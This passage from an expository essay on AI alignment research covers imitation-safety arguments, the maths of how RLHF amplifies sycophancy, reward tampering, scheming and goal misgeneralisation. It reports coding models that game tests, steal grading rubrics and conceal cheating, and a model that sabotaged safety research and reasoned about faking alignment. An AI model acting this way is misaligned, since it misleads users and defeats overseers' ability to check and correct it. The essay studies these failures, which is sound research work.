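| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unaltered model was already close to chance and the extra stories about bad AI had little room to make it look worse. They made no difference in situations they didn't cover. The stories about good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

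The differences shrank but did not vanish after the models had learned to be assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. Even the model that had read bad stories throughout pretraining now did better than the unaltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early contact with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They tested small models with multiple-choice questions and did no reinforcement learning on reasoning or agentic tasks, so the results show what the models predicted an AI system would choose, but are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

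A larger test gave a much weaker result. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world, between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who keep costs down. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on decisions in which the motives conflicted.

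Models trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% in the first model and profit-seeking fell to 46% in the second. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

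Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. Afterwards, one model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues cite mixed results from other teams. One at Anthropic found that similar effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while one at OpenAI found that they tended to disappear when models learned to reason. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that documents portraying reward hacking as acceptable failed to stop the broader misalignment that can follow from it.

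Pretraining text therefore seems to set a starting point that later training can override fairly easily. This weakens both the worry that pretraining permanently gives systems human aims and the hope that training them on better stories would make them safe.

### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) assume that a good imitator acts as people do, and they find this reassuring. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this.

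One can put the idea as an inequality. Let $B$ be some terrible course of events, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the imitator and the person would give to any course of events. Then

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B)\ \le\ P_{\text{person}}(B)+\delta$$

If people almost never bring $B$ about and the imitation is close, the imitator almost never brings it about either. The argument assumes that training aims only at matching human behaviour and that it succeeds. It also covers only extinction. An accurate imitator could still lie, steal or help to set up a dictatorship, because some people do these things.

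In most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer, something inside the imitator could pursue its own aims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, and that whatever makes these choices has the goal of accuracy, which it could serve best by seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component needs a model of what its choices do. The simplest model that fits its experience covers only the computation it is part of, since its choices have never visibly changed anything else. The component needs to know a lot about the Earth to predict people, but it may have that knowledge without treating the Earth as something it can act on.

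Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that a planning routine only returns a plan. A plan to order computers by email does nothing until something sends the emails. Scaffolds now send such emails, though the plan would still be the one the imitated person would have made.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden agent that behaves well in training to avoid being changed, and pursues its real aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would add nothing useful to a network trained to imitate. Another part of the network would do the imitating and the agent would only approve the result, so training would put the agent's parameters to better use. They admit that this argument depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive. They add that the original examples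 involved reinforcement learning, not imitation.

David Krueger also worried that a learner might adopt the rule "achieve this as well as possible" because it is simpler than "achieve this as a person would". But a predictor has to account for all of its data, and no human action in the data resembles taking over the world to ensure a task gets finished. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data came from distant intelligent beings, who could later insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter answer that the same hypothesis without the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

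The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that concludes it is in a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. The reply is that whoever writes such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so a model that imitates the writer faithfully would produce a vague fictional plan. The plan would not work even if the model were connected to the internet.

### Errors, strange prompts and many copies

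Real imitators make small mistakes that add up. If each action's probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$, then over $n$ actions $\delta$ can grow as large as $n\varepsilon$. With an error of one in 100,000 per action, the inequality guarantees nothing after 100,000 actions. A single mistake can also put the imitator in a situation no person would have reached, where its training is little help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deals with this by asking for help. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to consult the person it imitates. Suppose two plausible models of that person give an action 70% and 50%, and give the only alternative 30% and 50%. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, 50% and 30%, and asks for help in the remaining 20% of cases.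 Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how likely this imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. Its requests for help quickly become rare.

Ordinary language models lack that safeguard. Still, taking over the world would require a long series of well-chosen actions, which random errors are unlikely to produce. The errors would have to be consistently biased in one direction, and Cohen and Hutter's strongest reply is that nothing in pure imitation would cause such a bias.

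Unusual prompts are more of a problem, because a prompt can select whom the model imitates. The relevant probability is then that of the selected character, not that of people in general. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can do the same by accident. Cohen and Hutter can answer that even the worst people in history never gained total control. That answer holds only while the imitator's abilities stay within the range of the people it learned from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that predicts people could go beyond that range, because a prompt can ask for the work of a future expert more capable than anyone in the training data. There is also no record of what a person with total control over humanity would do. Most people might well refuse to end the species, but it seems less likely that all of them would give the power back.

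An imitator is even less comparable to a person when there are many copies of it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an imitator typically outperforms people by carrying out human actions faster and more consistently. A million copies working at 50 times human speed would do 50 million years of work in a year. No individual has ever dominated the world, but states and armies have come much closer, and a large group of imitators is more like a state than a person. Rare inclinations also matter more in a large group. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting something terrible, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies would try. The other copies would presumably imitate people who try to stop it, but that is no reassurance if all the copies received the same prompt and play the same character.

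### Adding reward to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning. They contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they think could pose a serious risk of extinction.

Developers often try to keep the benefits of imitation by penalising a model, during reinforcement learning, for straying from its base model. The usual penalty compares the new probabilities $\pi$ with the base model's probabilities $\beta$:

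$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the base model gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always taking that action is 6.9, however much damage the action does. A predictor that is unsure what a person would do in a new situation has to spread its probability over many actions, including bad ones, so the penalty for each is fairly small. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor, this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent.

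Cohen also co-wrote Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, which lists imitation as a source of risk. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's position, because the two concern different harms and different systems. Bengio and colleagues say that imitation plausibly passes on drives such as self-preservation, and they use "misalignment" for faults as mild as flattery. Cohen and Hutter deny only that a pure imitator would probably cause extinction. Their argument depends on imitation passing on human dispositions, since they expect the imitator to share people's reluctance to end humanity. The drives become much more dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, and Bengio and colleagues say that reinforcement learning amplifies the problem.

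LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes using contextualisation to prevent AI systems from acquiring human goals through imitation entirely, whereas Cohen and Hutter would have regulators treat imitators more leniently than long-term planning agents. Few of the leading systems would qualify for that leniency, though. Cohen and his co-authors on the reinforcement-learning paper describe every cutting-edge language model as a reinforcement-learning agent kept close to a predictive base model.

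## What reinforcement learning rewards and what it produces

If the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents kept close to an imitator, much depends on what the reinforcement adds. Its basic step is simple enough to work through by hand. The model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a person or a program assigns a reward $r$, and the training procedure changes the parameters $\theta$ by

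$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the policy-gradient update. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A reward of 1 makes the answer more likely next time, and a reward of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

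### A true answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model can give only two answers. The true answer points out the flaw, and raters approve of it 60% of the time. The flattering answer praises the plan, and raters approve of it 80% of the time. Approval gives a reward of 1 and disapproval gives 0. The model has a single parameter, the log-odds of flattery, which starts at 0, so each answer starts with a probability of one half.

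From this starting point, each approved flattering answer raises the parameter by $0.5\alpha$ and each approved true answer lowers it by the same amount. In 100 attempts, the model gives each answer about 50 times, and raters approve 40 of the flattering answers and 30 of the true ones, so the parameter rises by an average of $0.05\alpha$ per attempt. With $\alpha=1$, the probability of flattery is 51.2% after one average step, 90% after about 66 and 99% after about 540.

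The parameter rises because 80 is more than 60, and it would do so even in a lookup table with two entries. The calculation does not depend on whether an answer is true or on any wish to please. Most raters approve of the true answer, but it becomes less likely because raters approve of the other answer more often.

Many developers now use a variant that samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. At the start of the example, the subtraction would make an approved answer count as +0.3 and a rejected one as −0.7. The average step would still be $0.05\alpha$, and the division would roughly double it.

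The usual penalty for straying from the base model stops the drift before flattery reaches 100%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training optimises. With the approval rates as rewards and $\beta=10$, flattery ends at 88%. If the base model were already confident in the true answer and gave flattery a probability of only 1%, the same training would raise it to just 7%.

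### How strongly raters favour agreement

The 20-point gap in the example is larger than most of the gaps researchers have measured. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between answers. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three.

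Much of this preference is also harmless, since a user who is right deserves agreement. It matters most when the user is wrong, and here the collections differ. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project studying diverse values among people recruited in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The choice of raters and of what they are asked to judge therefore matters a good deal.

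A small bias can still have a large effect. Halving the gap in the two-answer example would double the time flattery takes to reach 90%, but without a penalty it would still reach that level.

In practice, the scores usually come from a reward model, also called a preference model, which developers train to predict raters' judgments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. When given common misconceptions, it scored persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake above plain corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

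Shapira and colleagues later measured how often reward models score sycophantic replies higher than corrections. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the rest.

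This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the best of 32 answers with the Claude 2 preference model made one kind of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake, less common, while reinforcement learning made it more common. Optimisation strengthens whatever scores well on the particular questions, and on most questions that can be the truth. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so reward can't be its only source.

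Bhattacharjee and colleagues then produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They had Claude write grading instructions for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude instructed the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained copies of a small Llama model with graders that emphasised the value and with graders that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end.

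That effect is modest, and the experimenters had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Putting a short profile of the user before the question caused a bigger increase without any training. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

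One remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever a model endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, each component added to a reward also gives the model something new to exploit. A model might learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses.

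### Whether reward becomes the goal

A model that flatters may have a habit of agreeing, or it may have learned to aim for approval. Bengio recommends predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This works only if training produces something that behaves like a goal and the person making the prediction knows which goal it is.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the best-known argument that a trained agent's goal could be reward itself, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box whose screen displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but everything it has observed fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the state of the world, or reward depends on what the camera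 sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the agent has learned that controlling the camera yields more reward than improving the world.

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this picture to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
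2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what an experiment costs against what it might learn.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. An experiment that separates the hypotheses is possible, and is cheap whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions open to it can probably do it. In this case that means taking lasting control of its reward.
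6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the people who want the camera back.

Several of these assumptions can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably violate the third, since "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that stores the results of simulated games. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes may violate the fourth, because an experiment would use up much of that time. The last two concern agents far more capable than people.

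The first assumption has drawn the most criticism. Critics object that a trained system need not think about the origin of its reward. Cohen replies that some tasks require it to. An agent that can master any unfamiliar video game must work out what produces points in that game and then pursue it, and it could apply this skill elsewhere. The reply is partly convincing, but points in a game are part of the task, and working out how to score them is very different from caring about the number that a training procedure uses afterwards.

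In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) starts from the update formula instead. Reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, and those computations are usually about the task. In Turner's example, someone rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network was processing trash and bins at the time, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and pick it up. If the bin is in a blue room, every success also ends with the robot looking at a blue wall. Nobody expects the robot to become obsessed with blue walls, and Turner asks why we should expect it to become obsessed with reward.

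Training that selects for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward in training, such as trash in bins for a trash-collecting robot. It therefore need not produce systems that want reward, although people commonly infer that it must. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim. An intelligent trash-collecting robot might even avoid its reward button, because it could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave nobody to pick up the trash.

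Turner limited the claim to policy-gradient methods and to systems that would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. Even with these limits, a weak point of the 2022 argument was its assumption that a system would acquire its habits before it learned what reward was. A language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any thoughts about reward that it already has. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still does not think ordinary training will produce it by itself. Another objection is that a simple update rule can train a network that does its own planning, which might be directed at reward.

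The most direct test gave Turner some support. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on a series of increasingly blatant ways to game its reward, then gave it access to the code that computed the reward. Claude rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This was more often than a system trained only to be helpful would have done it, but a model that mainly aimed for reward would have had little reason to do so this rarely.

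Turner is right that training a system with reward does not, by definition, make reward its goal. Cohen and colleagues start with an idealised agent that plans for reward and work out what it would do. Neither argument can establish what a particular model has learned.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) combine the two views in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a trained system as a collection of computations that compete for influence over its actions. A computation gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Predicting which motives will survive therefore requires working out what behaviour each would cause in training and how much reward that behaviour would receive.

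Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests it passes, and one test in 50 is wrong. An agent that simply writes the code the user wants will pass 98% of them. At least three other kinds of agent could pass them all:

- A reward-seeker passes every test because that brings reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power, and passes every test so that its developers will deploy it with its aims intact.
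- A third agent has a bundle of narrower motives and habits, one of which is to make tests pass whether or not they are right. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a kludge.

Their identical scores can't show which of them training has produced. The agent its developers wanted comes last, although training could still produce it. Training stops long before behaviour is optimal, and reinforcement can't strengthen a trick that the model never tries. An aim can also fit every training example and still fail when circumstances change.

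Other considerations have to break the tie, but they conflict, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which may make schemers more likely. On the other hand, habits are quicker to compute than plans, and patterns learned in pretraining persist.

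The model also doesn't account for developers testing systems before release and retraining those they dislike, which puts a crude reward-seeker at a disadvantage. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that a system's own reflection may change its motives after training, and that this might matter more than selection.

### Outcomes, horizons and feedback

In the debate about chess classifiers, LawZero's defenders place training methods on a scale according to how far the signal depends on outcomes, how long a period it covers, how tight the feedback is, and how much of the world lies between an output and its reward. The argument over what the trained system wants can obscure these differences by making reinforcement learning sound like a single thing that is either safe or dangerous.

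The behaviour that training favours depends partly on how long a period the reward covers. If a chatbot is rewarded for the user's rating of each answer, training can favour flattery. Rewarding it for whether the user is still subscribed after a year can also favour making the user dependent, discouraging other sources of advice and giving up approval now to gain more later. Only the second reward can reinforce a plan that takes months to work. Rewarding a model for solving equations, or for accurately forecasting an event that the forecast cannot affect, carries less risk than either.

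One participant in the debate pointed out that the scale compares methods that use the same amount of computing power, while developers usually aim for a certain level of ability. If predictors need more training than agents to become equally good at curing diseases, the extra training might bring back some of the agency. Nobody has measured the net effect. The scale is still more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because developers can use it to decide what to change. They could shorten the period or score the output itself instead of its effects.

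### Reward hacking in recent models

Coding agents are fairly far along this scale, since their reward often depends on whether software tests pass. Evaluations in 2026 found that they passed tests in several ways besides writing good code.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The Decoder reported that the model exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to conceal what it had done (*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators counted the cheating.

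Anthropic's models also try to hack their rewards. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

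In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit and completed well over 80% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. This is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning causes reward hacking, but one model is weak evidence.

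These rates differ so much partly because the tasks differ. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) focused on hard problems and found that nearly every leading coding model attempted to hack the reward, even though the experimenters had tried to secure the environment. Some models identified the environment as a benchmark and kept trying to hack the reward. Cheating has an advantage on hard tasks because honest work seldom earns the reward. A model that hasn't cheated on tasks it can solve may therefore still cheat when a task is beyond its ability.

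In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked at finished software instead. They gave agents 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, along with tests of individual features, and withheld other tests that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary incompetence, because a program can pass each simple test without the agent gaming the tests and still fail when its parts have to work together.

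### When hacking spreads

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether learning to rig tests changes a model in other ways. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that the testing software treated as success.

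The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to cheating. When the experimenters asked it to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in that setting, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

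The most effective remedy was telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

This result fits the persona account well. Cheating against instructions is evidence of a dishonest character, while cheating with permission is not. Similarly, training GPT-4o on insecure code written for a security class did not make it malicious. The result fits simple reward-seeking less well, because the reward was the same with either prompt and sabotaging safety research earned none. The model learned different things depending on what the rewarded behaviour meant in context.

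The wording apparently has to be present during training, since Jose and Stastny's documents condoning reward hacking did not stop the spread. The 12% is a poor guide to how often such sabotage occurs in released models, because the experimenters had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks worked.

### Separating a reward-seeker from a creature of habit

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why the motive behind reward hacking matters even when the hacking looks the same. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as its abilities grew, including ways to manipulate or overpower the people who control it. A model with habits fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. The two models should behave differently when the behaviour that usually earns reward no longer does.

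| Type of system | The grader's preferences change but the task does not | Developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Its behaviour follows the grader | It takes the offer |
| Schemer | It follows the grader while that helps it to be deployed | It probably declines, to avoid exposure |
| Reward-shaped habits | Its behaviour changes little | It depends on whether the offer resembles anything in training |

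A model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence. If it writes that an action will "get a high reward", it may be aiming at reward, using the phrase to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in stories.

Observing that a model stops cheating when told to is not enough either. In the experiment with contradictory coding tests, the sentence about priorities that ended the cheating made clear what the user wanted, but it also gave the models good reason to think a grader would want the same. A sharper test would be to tell a model that the user wants the specification followed but that the grader will score only the tests. A reward-seeker should then cheat, while a model that cheats only when the instructions are unclear should not.

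*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) takes this approach, changing what models believe about the grader and measuring how far their behaviour follows. It includes two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to hack the reward on coding tasks, one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. That training had made both models more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, so reinforcement can push a model towards reward-seeking, at least when it consistently rewards hacking. However, vigji did not find reward-seeking in Olmo 3, which had not been trained this way.

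## Whether training settles on stable goals

A model that has learned to rig tests may have a lasting goal or only a habit, and the difference shows when circumstances change. Experiments with video games were the first to show a trained agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

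Goal misgeneralisation is their name for this failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that falls into a pit has merely failed. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's course of behaviour, $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

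Goal misgeneralisation can be defined by comparing two probabilities of a system's behaviour. The first is its probability if the system is pursuing some reward function $R$. The second is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule $d$ that doesn't aim at anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first probability is higher on average but the system earns little of the intended reward.

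It is hard to tell from the score alone that an agent is ignoring the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a program that only moved and jumped to the right still got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

The other games produced similar mistakes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to find a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, much as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key in a maze without a door.

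In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level would then look for them anywhere. The cheese-seeking agent needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Both fixes require someone to notice which coincidence to remove, which is much easier in a game with one coin than in the training of a general assistant.

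Unlike these agents, language models have already learned a great deal before they are trained with rewards. The CoinRun agent started from nothing, so it probably learned "go right" because that was the easier goal to learn. In Baines and colleagues' dispatching experiment, the documents that the models had read beforehand determined which of two motives they followed in new cases, but changing 2% of the later training examples overrode much of that effect. In CoinRun, too, a few examples that distinguished the two goals were enough to correct the agent's goal.

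Developers can also tell a language model what they want. In the experiment with contradictory coding tests, adding one sentence of instruction ended the cheating. This was not an option with the CoinRun agent, which could not understand language and so could not be told that the goal was to reach the coin.

### Counting the possible goals

Two goals fitted the CoinRun agent's training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a far larger set of candidates. The general argument, known as the counting argument, goes as follows:

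1. Many different goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training.
2. Few of them are the goal its developers intended.
3. Training does not favour the intended goal strongly enough to make up for this.
4. The model will therefore probably end up with an unintended goal.

The first premise doesn't depend only on goals that coincide with good behaviour by luck, as going right did. Carlsmith also describes schemers, models that behave well in training so that their developers will deploy them with their aims intact. Almost any long-term aim could give a model reason to do this, provided it understands that it is in training. A model that wanted to cover the Moon in statues would answer maths questions as diligently as one that wanted to help. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, so there are "more" possible schemers.

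Almost everything depends on the third premise. Carlsmith puts most weight on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument "not especially principled". He gives an overall probability of about 25% that a model would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. This estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than people, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained by basic methods on long real-world tasks.

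### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They point out that the counting argument for scheming would also prove that neural networks never generalise, because many functions fit a network's training data and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other inputs.

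In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Only one of those ways is correct addition, yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Larger networks can represent more of the wrong functions, but they usually generalise better.

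A network can learn a function that fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Although many such networks exist, ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if one has no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses the line. It is one third if one picks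 the line's two ends at random, one half if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Likewise, "a random goal" is not well defined until someone specifies how training picks one.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replies that the comparison with addition rests on a mistake, which Hubinger later described as a basic mathematical one. Training selects settings of a network's parameters, and many settings can compute the same function. Simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, because the parameters a function doesn't need can take any value.

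An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a network's memory is 20,000 bits and a general rule for addition takes up 500 of them. The other 19,500 are free, so $2^{19{,}500}$ settings carry out the rule. Memorising 992 sums at about 14 bits each takes roughly 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 free and so only $2^{6{,}000}$ settings. Counted this way, a network that fits the data is overwhelmingly likely to have learned to add. The count now agrees with experience, and Hubinger thinks a counting argument about goals can still work if it counts settings this way.

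But the corrected argument is about simplicity, which doesn't consistently favour either side. "Go right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin", so the agent learned it when both rules fitted the training levels. Once 2% of the coins were somewhere other than the far right, the agent learned to look for coins, even though a huge number of strange rules still fitted. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay used this result to argue that the number of goals that fit isn't enough to infer a bad goal.

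Another reader answered that this kind of correction would not work on a schemer. Moving the coin ruled out "go right" because an agent with that goal failed the new levels, but a schemer would pass them whatever its goal. The same reader conceded that a CoinRun agent is nowhere near capable of this, and that deception takes extra computation because the system must track both the truth and its story. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that nobody could stop it.

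In the discussion below the 2026 post, a defender of counting arguments says that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the goals sampled under almost any reasonable method. The post's author replies with an analogy from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to find one that reliably produces AI systems that leave people alive.

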